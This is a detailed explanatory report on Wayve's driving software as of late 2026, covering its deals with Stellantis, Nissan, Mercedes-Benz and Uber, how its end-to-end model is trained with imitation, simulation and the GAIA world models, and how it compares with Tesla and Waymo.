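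Both arguments can be right, because they concern different commitments. The four agreements are fair evidence that Stellantis wants to supply robotaxis, but weak evidence that those robotaxis will use Wayve's software, since Stellantis could drop Wayve and keep most of its vehicle programme. A paid contract to fit Wayve's software to a named van or car would be much stronger evidence, and an order from Uber would be stronger still.

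### From June to December 2026

By early December 2026, no binding robotaxi contract between the three companies had become public. One may exist, since companies sometimes keep supply contracts private, but it would be unusual for a listed carmaker to hide an order for a large fleet.

Stellantis (2026) said it would demonstrate an L4-Ready Platform robotaxi at MOVE, a transport exhibition in London, on 17 and 18 June, which explains the timing of the announcement. Based on the pictures, Auto Express suggested that the taxis might be unique models rather than versions of existing vehicles. *Stellantis dévoile trois premières mondiales à l'IAA 2026* (Bouchaala, 2026) reports that Stellantis's commercial-vehicle division unveiled an autonomous vehicle called BOW at a trade show in September. Connecting BOW with Wayve would be a guess. Exhibiting a vehicle is evidence of design work, but it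 doesn't show that the vehicle can drive itself.

The three companies have not reported a road test of a Stellantis robotaxi running Wayve's software. The supervised rides that began in London in September are part of a separate partnership between Wayve and Uber.

Two of Stellantis's other partners, Bolt and Pony.ai, began testing five cars in Luxembourg in November, with safety operators on board and no public passengers, according to Browning (2026), in *Bolt starts self-driving operations in Luxembourg*. The three companies had announced the testing programme in June and said they aimed to be ready for driverless operation by the end of it, according to WebWire's *Bolt, Pony.ai and Stellantis to launch autonomous mobility testing program in Luxembourg*. Stellantis was to supply a people carrier, reported 陈 (2026), in *小马智行联合Bolt、Stellantis在卢森堡启动Robotaxi测试*. But *Robotaxis au Luxembourg*,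 from the small French site AtmoGreen Studio, says the five cars are electric SUVs from the Chinese brand Arcfox. It is the only source for this detail. If it is right, Stellantis had not yet put its own van into these tests 13 months after announcing that Peugeots would be on Luxembourg's roads within months.

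## How does Wayve sell its software to carmakers?

Wayve licenses its AI Driver to carmakers, which install it in cars they sell under their own names. Nissan, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz have agreed to use it for driver assistance, but none of them sells a car with it yet. The first, a Nissan, is due between April 2027 and March 2028. In all three cases the driver will have to keep watching the road. Wayve says the same software will eventually drive without anyone watching, but people in the industry disagree about how much driver-assistance products help in developing self-driving ones.

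### One base model for many cars

The carmaker chooses the vehicle, the sensors and the onboard computer. Wayve trains one large model for all its customers, then adapts it to each car's sensors and shrinks it to run on that car's computer. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, recorded in autumn 2025, Kendall said the base model takes more than 99% of the cost, time and effort. If that is right, Wayve can add customers cheaply, and each one helps pay for the base model.

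Kendall's figure covers only Wayve's work on the model. The carmaker still has to test the complete car, get it approved and support it for years. Judging by the dates, this seems to take much longer than adapting the model. Wayve first drove in Tokyo, in a Nissan, about four months before the two companies gave journalists rides there in September 2025, but the production car will come at least a year and a half after those rides. With Stellantis, Wayve had a prototype running in less than two months, but the first cars are due in 2028.

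Wayve also gives carmakers tools to adjust how their cars drive. Kendall told Sequoia that manufacturers care about a car's "driving personality" because they don't want their cars to feel like a competitor's. Two brands could start from the same base model but choose different settings for how firmly the car brakes or how readily it changes lanes.

Carmakers may not need to add any hardware for driver assistance. Kendall said in March 2025 that the software could use the cameras, radar and processors they were already fitting, according to All Global News' *Wayve CEO on Scaling Autonomous Driving Technology*. For higher levels of automation, he favours a fuller set of sensors, with cameras and radar all round and a forward-facing lidar, which measures distance with laser light. He told Sequoia that the mass-produced parts for this set cost under $2,000.

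Wayve's claim that one foundation model covers everything from hands-off assistance to driverless cars is about the software. A customer who buys a Level 2 car shouldn't expect a download to turn it into a Level 4 car, because the car would also need backup brakes, steering and power. Carmakers have little reason to pay for these when a driver is there to take over.

### What is known about the fees

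Wayve and its three customers have not published any fees. Suppliers of car software often charge for the initial engineering work and then collect a royalty on each car, and some take a share of drivers' subscription fees. Wayve could be using any of these arrangements.

The price drivers pay for driver assistance gives a rough idea of what a carmaker could pay a software supplier. BMW was to charge €1,450 for a Level 2 motorway assistant, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites the trade publication Electrive. That price would have to cover sensors, computing and the carmaker's profit as well as the software. A system for city driving might sell for more.

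The second comes from WeRide, a Chinese company that sells a Level 2++ system and also runs robotaxis. WeRide reported revenue of $51 million from all its businesses in its half-year results, *截至2026年6月30日止六个月的中期业绩公告* (2026), and said it had shipped about 30,000 driver-assistance units in the second quarter alone. Even if all the revenue had come from those units, it would average only $1,700 each. The true figure must be well below that, because robotaxis and driverless minibuses were a large part of the business.

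If its fees were small, Wayve would need its software in a lot of cars. It made a pre-tax loss of £62 million in the year to August 2024, when it had 263 employees, according to Tech.eu's *Wayve sees leap in headcount to 650, amid expansion into new markets* (2025). At a hypothetical $500 a car, covering a loss of that size would take about 160,000 cars a year. Wayve's costs have surely grown since, as its staff had risen to about 650 by July 2025.

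Wayve does not appear to need the income urgently. Its accounts for the year to August 2023 showed no revenue, as City AM's *Wayve* reported, and investors have covered its costs. In February 2026, Kendall told Reuters, in a report carried by Zawya, that the company still had the "vast majority" of the $1.05 billion it raised in 2024.

### The three customers

| Carmaker | Product | Level | First cars | Status of the deal |
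|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | Next-generation ProPILOT | Level 2++ (Wayve writes "L2+") | Elgrand van in Japan, year ending March 2028 | Definitive agreements, signed in 2025 |
| Stellantis | STLA AutoDrive | Level 2++ | North America, 2028; no model named | Partnership under which Stellantis "plans to integrate" the software |
| Mercedes-Benz | Assistance in cities and on motorways; no product name | Not stated, but the driver stays responsible | Within two years of September 2026; no model named | Definitive production agreement |

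**Nissan** has the firmest plan. It plans to use Wayve's software in the next generation of ProPILOT, its driver-assistance system. ProPILOT launched in 2016 for single-lane motorway driving, and a multi-lane, hands-off version followed in 2019, according to RTTNews' *Nissan Motor And Wayve Partner To Integrate AI Into Next-Gen ProPILOT*. The next generation is meant to handle city streets as well. Nissan intends to put it in a wide range of vehicles in markets including Japan and North America, and described itself as the first carmaker to commit to Wayve's software at scale, according to Just Auto.

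The first model is the Elgrand, a large people carrier. Nissan demonstrated the system in prototypes based on a different vehicle, the electric Ariya, with 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar, according to S&P Global's *Nissan unveils ProPILOT featuring AI in Ariya prototypes for urban navigation*. Nissan is buying much of the driving software but adding its own lidar-based technology, Ground Truth Perception, to help the car avoid collisions. It may be keeping this part of the safety work in-house deliberately, since its technology chief has said that it is hard to see how Wayve's model makes decisions.

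**Stellantis** has said less about its car than Nissan has. In May, it said it would add Wayve's software to STLA AutoDrive, its driver-assistance platform, for hands-free driving from door to door, but it did not name a brand, model, price or number of cars. Nissan and Mercedes called their agreements definitive, but Stellantis did not. Musa's count of three production deals in nine months includes the Stellantis agreement, which is the least firm of the three, judging by the published wording.

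**Mercedes-Benz** has signed a firm contract with Wayve. *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the companies gave no SAE level, no models and no date more exact than "within the next two years". They said Wayve had already connected its software to Mercedes's hardware, its MB.OS operating system and its map interfaces. Wayve had been looking for German customers since at least March 2025, when it opened a base near Stuttgart, Mercedes's home city.

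Mercedes already has a similar product, MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it developed with Nvidia. It follows a navigation route through city streets while the driver watches. In *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, La Rocco reports that the system is on sale in China and North America, and that Mercedes plans to let selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich try it at the end of 2026 and to take orders in Germany in the first half of 2027. Lambert counts three separate driving systems at Mercedes, including Wayve's.

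On 16 October, less than four weeks after signing with Wayve, Mercedes extended its partnership with Nvidia. Zurvas (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*, quotes Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, calling Nvidia "our most important strategic partner in automated driving". The extension covers city driving, parking and, eventually, Level 4 luxury taxis, but the companies gave no launch date for the taxis (Nordqvist, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*). Mercedes might use Wayve's software in certain countries, in certain models or across a large share of its range. The Wayve contract is good evidence that a demanding customer thinks the software is worth using, but until Mercedes says where it will use it, we can infer very little about sales.

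No carmaker had publicly postponed a Wayve launch by early December 2026. In April 2025, CleanTechnica's *Nissan to Launch the Next Generation of Autonomous Driving Technology* (2025) gave fiscal 2027 as Nissan's launch date, and Nissan still had the same target in July 2026. That fiscal year runs until March 2028, so Nissan could meet its target even if the consumer cars Wayve promised "from 2027" did not arrive until early 2028.

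### Does driver assistance lead to robotaxis?

Kendall argues that driver assistance gives Wayve three things it needs for Level 4: income, a large supply of driving data, and cars that already have most of the right equipment.

The income is plausible but some way off. WeRide's results offer mild support, since the company says driver assistance helped raise its gross margin from 30.6% to 36.6% in a year. But WeRide still lost $116 million in six months, so income from driver assistance can fall short of what robotaxis cost.

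The data could be much more valuable. In a hypothetical case, a test fleet of 200 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would cover 10 million miles. If carmakers sold 100,000 cars with Wayve's software, and each drove 10,000 miles a year, they would cover a billion. Rare events, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, would turn up about a hundred times as often. When a driver takes over, the car can also record what the software was about to do and what the driver did instead.

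It is unclear how much of this data Wayve would receive. Carmakers control what their cars upload, their customers have privacy rights, and sending video from every journey would be expensive. Kendall says Wayve already collects data from manufacturers and other sources. The three customers have not said whether recordings from their cars will be used to train the base model, which their competitors also use.

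If carmakers fit the same cameras, radar and lidar in private cars and taxis, mass production should make those sensors cheaper. Backup systems would fall less in price, because Level 2 cars don't need them.

The opposing argument is that a system can be good enough to sell with a human fallback but still far from good enough to drive alone. Suppose that once every 1,000 miles, the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash unless the driver stepped in. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have to step in about ten times a year, and might still be delighted with the car. If the driver misses only one in 1,000 of these mistakes, the car will crash about once every million miles, which is less often than the American average of roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles.

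Without her, the same software would crash every 1,000 miles. It would have to become 500 times better to match the average driver. If the software made her so relaxed that she missed one mistake in 100, the pair would crash every 100,000 miles, five times as often as the average driver. (The figures for the software and the woman are invented, and the example leaves out crashes that other people cause.) So we could not judge how well the software would drive by itself from happy customers and a good safety record at Level 2.

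Test drives have the same problem. An engineer with two decades' experience in driver assistance felt "cautious optimism" after riding in a Wayve car near Stuttgart one December morning, according to Driving Vision News (2026). La Rocco had a similar experience in central Berlin with Mercedes's Nvidia-based system, which coped with cargo bikes, reversing lorries and roadworks without anyone taking over. But the car took one right turn a little too fast, and a cyclist had to swerve round it. A reviewer can reasonably treat that as a blemish on an impressive drive, but for a driverless taxi making thousands of right turns a day, the important question is how often it happens, which nobody can judge from one drive.

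Mercedes restricts its driving software much more when it lets the driver look away. Its Level 2 system drives across whole cities, but Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, works only at up to 95 km/h on German motorways, in the right-hand lane, behind another vehicle and above 4°C, according to Popa. Popa wrote in September that Mercedes still sells Drive Pilot, while Machine Herald reported in February that Mercedes had removed it from the updated S-Class. Both could be true if the system remained available in another model. Machine Herald also says BMW was dropping its own €6,000 Level 3 system, which worked only below 60 km/h and had attracted few buyers. This is evidence that Level 3 is hard to sell, but not necessarily that Level 4 is hard to build.

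Tesla is the closest test of Wayve's plan. It has sold supervised driving software for years and moved to an end-to-end model some time ago. Yet in May 2026, Claims Journal linked to a story in which Elon Musk expected cars without human monitors to be in widespread use in America later that year. Tesla's very large fleet of customers' cars had evidently not made driverless service common by then. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Wayve can add radar and lidar.

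Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, developed driverless cars without selling driver assistance first. It now offers paid rides in about a dozen cities, but getting there took more than a decade. WeRide does both, but it started with robotaxis and added driver assistance later, so its example doesn't show that selling driver assistance leads to robotaxis. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that deploying driverless systems safely across the United States would take at least another decade and probably require new inventions.

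The commercial side of Wayve's argument has better support so far than the technical side. Stellantis signed the robotaxi memorandum less than a month after the driver-assistance deal, and Nissan is also working on a robotaxi with Wayve. For both carmakers, engineers can reuse what they learn about connecting the software to the vehicles. Mercedes is the counterexample, because its announced Level 4 plans are with Nvidia. The most useful evidence on the technical side would be how often drivers of Nissan's cars have to prevent a crash, and how quickly that number falls. Those figures can't exist until the Elgrand goes on sale.

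### The rival suppliers

Nvidia competes with Wayve but is also a shareholder and supplier. Besides processors, it sells carmakers a complete driving system called DRIVE AV, which it introduced in the Mercedes CLA. Nvidia says DRIVE AV supports both Level 2 assistance and "level 4-ready" cars, and it is preparing a level 4-ready S-Class with Mercedes. Wayve is therefore not the only company promising one system for every level. Its advantage is that it can offer its software on chips from companies other than Nvidia, which has a reason to prefer its own.

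Qualcomm is in a similar position. It has invested in Wayve and offers Wayve's software on its driving computer, but it also sells driver-assistance software that it developed with BMW. A carmaker that buys a Qualcomm computer can choose either Wayve's software or Qualcomm's.

Mobileye, an Israeli company, has supplied driver-assistance chips to carmakers for many years, usually with its own software on them. Unlike Wayve, it has long relationships with carmakers and many cars already using its chips. Mobileye also wants to run its own robotaxi service, according to Carscoops' *Uber's Next Robotaxi Could Be A Stellantis Minivan*, which could put it in competition with some of the companies it supplies. Wayve avoids this conflict by leaving the robotaxi service to Uber.

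The Chinese suppliers are ahead of Wayve in getting products into customers' cars. Momenta sells city driving assistance to Chinese and foreign carmakers, including Mercedes in China, and is probably the third supplier in Lambert's count. WeRide says carmakers have chosen its Level 2++ system for more than 30 models, and it is testing the system on roads in France, Germany and Japan. Wayve has bases in Germany and Japan and a customer in each. Supplying systems for large numbers of cars also tests things that a demonstration doesn't, such as whether updates work and how a supplier handles faults.

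### Buying instead of building

A carmaker that buys driving software can offer it sooner than if it developed its own, and it shares the development cost with its competitors. Kendall says the industry builds about 90 million cars a year, and that Tesla, which develops its own system, makes only a couple of million. Few other manufacturers sell enough cars to justify training a large driving model on their own. A carmaker that buys can also switch suppliers if another offers better software, although it would have to repeat much of the integration and testing.

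The same arrangement leaves the carmaker dependent on a company it doesn't control. The carmaker can't easily fix a model it didn't train, and Wayve, which is losing money, would have to support cars for ten years or more after they are sold. Customers and regulators will go to the carmaker first after a crash because its name is on the car. At Level 2, the carmaker can often point to the driver's duty to supervise. With "eyes-off" driving, as Kendall acknowledged to Sequoia, a manufacturer can take on liability for the journey. It would then be responsible for decisions made by another company's software.

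Wayve's customers are all limiting their dependence on Wayve. Nissan is adding its own collision-avoidance technology, Stellantis is putting the AI Driver inside a platform it owns, and Mercedes is paying for several systems at once. These precautions make Wayve easier to replace.

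## How does Wayve's driving software work?

Wayve's AI Driver is a neural network that takes in readings from a car's cameras and other sensors and outputs a path for the car to follow. It is an end-to-end model, meaning engineers train the whole network together, largely on recordings of people driving. They don't write a rule for every situation, and the car can drive somewhere new without an HD map, which is a centimetre-scale map of lanes, kerbs and signals. Tesla and Waymo now train their software in a similar way. The three companies differ more in their sensors, their maps and how they check the network's output.

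### A cyclist pulls out beside a parked van

As an example, a car is travelling along a London street at 20 miles an hour, or 9 metres a second. Twenty metres ahead, a cyclist is riding near the left-hand kerb at 4 metres a second. A delivery van is parked 12 metres in front of her, and she glances over her right shoulder. She will reach the van in three seconds, and the car will catch up with her in four, as she is riding round the van.

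A conventional system deals with this in stages, each with its own software. The numbers below are invented.

| Stage | What the software does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Finds objects in the sensor readings | Cyclist 20 m ahead, moving at 4 m/s; van 32 m ahead, stationary |
| Localisation | Matches the surroundings to the HD map | The car's position in its lane, to within centimetres |
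| Prediction | Estimates where each object will go | 60% chance that the cyclist pulls out, 40% that she stops behind the van |
| Planning | Compares possible paths, using rules and costs | Slow to 4 m/s and stay behind her |
| Control | Turns the path into commands | Brake gently, keep the wheel straight |

The right-hand column doesn't include the glance. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that in early systems, a programmer chose what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether it was signalling. If nobody created an entry for "has looked behind her", that information is lost after the first stage, so even an excellent planner can't use it. The perception software may also calculate only a 70% chance that an object is a cyclist rather than someone pushing a bike, but pass on "cyclist"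 without the uncertainty.

An end-to-end model takes in camera images, the car's speed and a direction from the satnav. Its layers turn these into a large set of numbers whose meanings no engineer chose, instead of a hand-designed list of objects. The last layers turn those numbers into a path, and a simpler controller steers and brakes to follow it. If drivers in the training recordings tended to ease off when a cyclist looked back, the network can learn to connect the glance with slowing down, even if no engineer thought of it. Wayve claims a similar ability, telling IoT Insider in September that its software can judge whether a cyclist will move round a parked car much as a person would.

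But the network may also discard the cyclist's glance. It has to compress millions of pixels into one path, and training preserves only the details that improve its results. If few cyclists in the recordings looked back, or their heads were only a few pixels wide, the network may not use glances at all, and reading its code would not reveal this.

With a conventional system, an engineer investigating a near miss with a cyclist can check whether the software failed to detect her, mispredicted her path, or planned badly. An end-to-end model is harder to separate into these steps. Wayve's engineers can recover some of this information by training extra outputs that show, for example, the network's estimates of how far away each surface is and what colour a traffic light is. kvynlim's technical analysis of Wayve (2026), an unofficial compilation, describes these outputs as aids for training and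 inspection, which the car does not use to choose its path. An engineer could therefore find that the network had located the cyclist correctly and still not know why the car failed to slow down.

### What an HD map adds

The HD map doesn't help much with the cyclist, who isn't on it. It helps more with things the car can't see yet, such as a stop line hidden behind a bus or a lane that ends round the next bend. It also gives the software another source for lane positions when worn paint or low sun makes the lanes hard to see.

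In return, somebody has to survey the streets and keep the map up to date. If a road crew moves a lane overnight, the map is wrong by morning, and the software needs a way to detect the change. J. Dickmann, the engineer who tried Wayve's car near Stuttgart and took part in a well-known Mercedes self-driving demonstration in 2013, thinks conventional systems struggled to spread for related reasons. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025) wrote that each new region or vehicle model "effectively reset parts of the engineering and safety case".

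Wayve's car gets ordinary satnav directions, such as "turn left at the next junction", and works out the lanes itself. This means it can start driving in a new city sooner, but it is little evidence of how well the car will drive there.

### Learning by imitation

The basic training method is imitation of recorded human driving. The recordings come from Wayve's own drivers and from delivery vans run by companies such as Asda, Ocado and DPD. By 2025 they amounted to tens of petabytes (tens of millions of gigabytes), according to Ingenia. Most driving is uneventful, so Wayve's engineers use software to search the recordings for unusual scenes and situations that the current model handles badly, and train more heavily on those.

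For each moment in a recording, the engineers have what the sensors picked up and the path that the human driver then took. They show the network the sensor readings, let it propose a path, and measure how far the proposal is from the human's. A simple version of this measure, called the loss, is:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ‖ f(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ ‖²

In this formula, oᵢ is what the sensors recorded at moment i, aᵢ is the path the human took, and f(oᵢ; θ) is the path the network produces. The parameters θ are the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output. The formula squares the gap between the two paths at each of the N moments and takes the average.

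If the network's path is 0.1 metres from the human's after one second, 0.3 metres after two and 0.6 metres after three, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, and the loss is their sum, 0.46. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times.

Squaring the gap works badly when there are two good paths. Suppose half the drivers in the recordings stayed behind the cyclist and the other half moved two metres to the right to pass her. The path with the lowest average loss is one metre to the right, which no driver chose and could take the car very close to her. Developers therefore often train a network to give several possible paths with a probability for each. Wayve has not published the loss it uses for its current product.

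A network that learns by imitating human drivers also copies their bad habits. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve can tell from its human driving data when a style goes from "helpfully assertive" to "unhelpfully aggressive". That helps with style, but careful drivers seldom get into trouble, so even a network that copies them perfectly will have few examples of how to get out of it.

### Why small errors add up

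A network can imitate human drivers very accurately on recordings and still drive badly on the road, where its own decisions affect which images it receives next. In a recording, the human is in control, so the next image is the same whatever the network outputs.

If the car drifts 20 centimetres too close to the cyclist, the network has little to copy, because few human drivers passed that close. Its next decision is more likely to be wrong, which may take the car into a situation with even fewer human examples.

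Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, then at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Let e be the chance of a wrong decision at each step in familiar situations, and T the number of steps. The expected number of wrong decisions is eT if mistakes stay isolated, but in the worst case it can grow as eT² if mistakes lead to more mistakes.

With e = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the results are very different:

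- isolated mistakes: eT = 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1
- compounding mistakes: eT² = 0.0001 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 100

At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds of driving. The car makes one wrong decision in about ten such drives in the first case, but could average up to 100 per drive in the second.

The formula squares the number of decisions because a longer drive has both more chances for a first mistake and more decisions left for that mistake to spoil. A mistake at the start could make all 1,000 decisions wrong, and one at the halfway point could ruin the remaining 500. On average, a first mistake could spoil about 500 decisions. The car makes one in roughly one drive out of ten, so this simple model gives around 50 wrong decisions per drive, which is within the formula's looser upper limit of 100. Doubling the length of the drive would double the number of isolated mistakes but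 quadruple the limit for compounding mistakes.

Real cars usually do much better than the worst case, because the lane markings remain visible after a small drift and the recordings include some small corrections. A wrong decision also isn't always dangerous. But adding more recordings of good driving can be a slow way to improve, because it reduces e but leaves the T² in the formula unchanged.

### Corrections, rewards and simulation

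Engineers can reduce the T² growth in error by collecting examples of recovery. They let the network drive with a safety driver at the wheel. When the car drifts towards the cyclist and the driver steers away, the car records its position and the driver's correction, and the engineers add both to the training data. Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, later showed that repeatedly collecting an expert's answers in the situations a model's own actions lead to can make total error grow in proportion to T instead of T², provided the expert could recover from a single mistake without much trouble.

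In reinforcement learning, the network tries different actions and receives a score for the results instead of copying a human path. A designer might give one point for each metre of progress and subtract 20 for harsh braking and a million for hitting someone. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the expected total. Because training includes the results of the network's own mistakes, the network can learn to recover from them. But it can also learn unsafe driving if the scores are poorly chosen. Without a penalty for passing too close, it could learn to squeeze past cyclists at full speed as long as it didn't touch them.

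A network can't be allowed to make millions of mistakes on public roads, so most of this training has to happen in simulation. The simulator has to do more than replay recordings, because the cameras filmed only from the human driver's path. If the network steers half a metre further left, the simulator has to produce the view from there. kvynlim describes a Wayve system called PRISM-1 that rebuilds a recorded street in 3D, including moving cyclists and opening car doors, so a simulator can show it from new positions.

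The other road users in a simulation also have to react realistically. If a simulated cyclist keeps riding into the side of a car, or always gets out of the way, the driving software learns the wrong behavior. Kendall described the difficulty to Sequoia by saying, "If you have a perfect simulator, you've solved self driving."

### From a 250-metre lane to GAIA

Wayve's first demonstration used reinforcement learning. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall et al., 2018) describes a version in which a small car with a single camera had to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The neural network driving the car began with random parameters. A safety driver took over whenever the car was about to leave the lane, and the network's score was the distance travelled before the driver took over. It learned to follow the lane after about 20 minutes of driving.

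The experiment showed that a real car could learn to follow a lane from very little experience with a very simple score. But the task involved no traffic, junctions or cyclists, so it couldn't show whether the method would work in a city.

In the same year, Wayve put its first world model on the road. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will unfold. According to Kendall, this one had about 100,000 parameters and produced an image of the road of only 30 by 3 pixels. Wayve trained the driving network in these predicted scenes, so it could learn from situations the car had not physically driven through.

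GAIA is the much larger successor, and Wayve has presented three versions.

| Model | Date | Size and data | Main advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-1 | 2023 | 9 billion parameters; about 4,700 hours of British driving | Video that responds to text and to the car's actions |
| GAIA-2 | March 2025 | Driving in Britain, the United States and Germany | Several camera views at once, with detailed control of the scene |
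| GAIA-3 | December 2025 | 15 billion parameters; about ten times GAIA-2's data | Designed for testing driving models |

GAIA-1 works rather like a language model. It turns each video frame into a series of tokens and predicts the next tokens from the earlier ones. The Decoder's *Wayve's GAIA-1 9B generates synthetic video to train autonomous vehicles* reports that the model grew from one billion parameters to nine between June 2023 and the full release that October. It accepts video, text and driving actions as inputs, according to Wayve (2023), so an engineer can give it the start of a scene and have it generate what would happen if the car turned right. About 6.5 billion of the parameters predict the tokens and 2.6 billion turn them back into video, according to kvynlim. Training the predictor took 15 days on 64 Nvidia A100 processors.

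With GAIA-2, Wayve switched to diffusion, which starts with random noise and gradually removes it until a plausible scene is left. The model works on compressed video. According to kvynlim's figures, it reduces each block of 32 by 32 pixels, over eight frames and three colours, from 24,576 numbers to 64, making it 384 times smaller.

An engineer can set the weather, the time of day, the number of lanes, and the position and direction of other road users, according to *GAIA-2* (2025). In the cyclist example, the engineer could generate the same street at dusk, in rain, with the van parked further out and the cyclist arriving one second later.

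This is most useful for rare events. In the United States, a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles, and only 0.064% of crashes involve hitting a tree, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. At those rates, a tree collision happens about once every 836 million miles. A test fleet driving 10 million miles a year would have one about every 84 years, and deliberately causing them on real roads would be dangerous.

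GAIA-3 is twice the size of GAIA-2, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports, and EVMagz describes it as a tool for safety-critical "what-if" tests. It can change the car's path while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged, according to kvynlim's *World Models & End-to-End Approaches in Autonomous Driving*. That would let engineers see what the cameras would have recorded in a real encounter with a cyclist if the car had braked half a second later. GAIA-3 can also redraw a scene as another car's sensors would have captured it, which is useful to Wayve because it sells to several carmakers.

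But a generated video can look convincing and still show the wrong outcome. GAIA learned mostly from ordinary driving, so its predictions are probably least reliable in the violent, unusual situations that engineers most want to test. If a generated cyclist recovers from a wobble that would have knocked a real one off, the driving model will appear to have avoided a crash that would have happened on a real road.

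### The LINGO language models

Wayve began working on language in 2021. To train LINGO-1, which it released in 2023, it asked its drivers to talk through what they were doing as they drove around Britain. LINGO-1 could comment on a drive and answer questions, but it could not control the car.

LINGO-2, released in 2024, could also drive. It takes in images and words and produces driving actions and a commentary. A passenger could use words to instruct the car, for example to pull over on the left. kvynlim says Wayve tested it on public roads.

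Wayve's researchers also built a test called LingoQA, which has 419,000 question-and-answer pairs about 28,000 short clips from central London. People answered 96.6% of questions truthfully, while GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered 59.6% truthfully. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4V, so the comparison is largely out of date.

The explanations from Wayve's LINGO model can help engineers and reassure passengers, but they may not give the real reason for the car's behavior. A model trained on human commentary learns what a driver would plausibly say. If the car brakes behind a cyclist, LINGO might explain that the cyclist could pull out, even if the car was actually reacting to a van's brake lights. Engineers could test this by editing the cyclist out of the scene and checking whether the car still slows down.

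### What runs in the car

Neither GAIA nor LINGO is Wayve's driving product. GAIA generates video for training and testing, and with 15 billion parameters it is probably too slow to run in a car that has to react in a fraction of a second. Kendall credits world-model training with some of the car's behaviour, such as creeping forward at a blind junction until it can see. This suggests that the driving model has learned to predict traffic, but not that it generates GAIA's videos on the road. Kendall said in autumn 2025 that the LINGO demonstrations ran outside the vehicle because the computers in current cars were too small, and that Nvidia's newer Thor processor would have room for LINGO. Wayve has not said that the cars carrying Uber passengers in London use LINGO.

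The driving model runs entirely on the car's computer, according to the February release that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan published, so the car doesn't need a data connection to brake for a cyclist. Wayve has not said how large the current model is. kvynlim's analysis gives "tens of millions of parameters" and six cameras, but those figures probably describe an older version.

The sensors vary from car to car.

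| Vehicle | Cameras | Radar | Lidar | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Mustang Mach-E tested near Stuttgart, December 2025 | All round | Front | None | Nvidia processors under the boot floor |
| Mach-E on Uber in London, September 2026 | "Surround sensors", not itemised | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nissan driver-assistance prototype, 2025 | 11 | 5 | 1 | Not stated |
| Nissan Leaf robotaxi prototype, March 2026 | All round | All round, plus forward imaging radar | 1, at the front | Two Nvidia Thor processors |

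The sensors complement one another. A camera captures colour, brake lights and the cyclist's glance, but software has to infer her distance from the image. Radar measures distance and approach speed directly and works in fog, but gives only a rough outline. Lidar measures her position and shape precisely but can't show whether a traffic light is red. The Mach-E near Stuttgart managed with cameras and one radar, but the morning was dry and the sun wasn't low. Dickmann, a radar specialist, thought the radar coverage looked sparse and wanted to see the car in heavy rain, snow and glare.

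The Leaf is closer to what Wayve plans for driverless use. Wayve (2026) announced that Nissan is giving it backup systems and that Wayve and Uber intend to use it in Tokyo from late 2026. It still uses no HD map. *Wayve Gen 3 robot vehicle platform to be built on Nvidia Drive* (Awan, 2025) reported that Wayve's third generation of development vehicles is based on the same Thor processor.

Wayve's software also produces what Claims Journal calls a safety map. This is a temporary picture of the traffic around the car, unlike an HD map, and the software uses it to identify safe paths. For the cyclist, it would presumably mark the space she occupies and the space she might move into, leaving a path behind her and perhaps a wide one around her. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, argued that rules written in advance become "brittle" in unforeseen situations, whereas human drivers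 become more cautious.

It is unclear how separate this safety map is from the rest of the network. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram and an "Emergency Reflex", which could use additional sensors, in a 2024 Wayve blog post. Both may be the same thing as the safety map. If the safety map is part of the same network, one flaw could make the car misjudge both the path and its safety, just as a faulty shared connector can disable both brake controllers. A separate check would protect better against this, but Kendall has been sceptical of combining learned driving with fixed rules, saying that such hybrids often "get the worst of both worlds".

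### Tesla and Waymo in late 2026

| | Wayve | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, with radar and lidar on some cars | Cameras | Cameras, radar and lidar |
| Maps | Ordinary navigation | Ordinary navigation | HD maps |
| Driving model | End-to-end; size not published | End-to-end; about 10 billion parameters | Several large networks, trained together |
| Safety checks | Safety map; few details published | Few details published | Separate software checks each path |

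Tesla's method is the closest to Wayve's. Its network takes in camera images, navigation maps and data on the car's own motion, according to Teslarati. It uses no radar, lidar or HD maps, according to the profile of Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, that accompanies *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Elluswamy has said that Tesla abandoned its earlier modular design, although it was easier to debug, because "codifying human values was really difficult". Such values affect, for example, how much room a car leaves a cyclist and how long it waits before passing.

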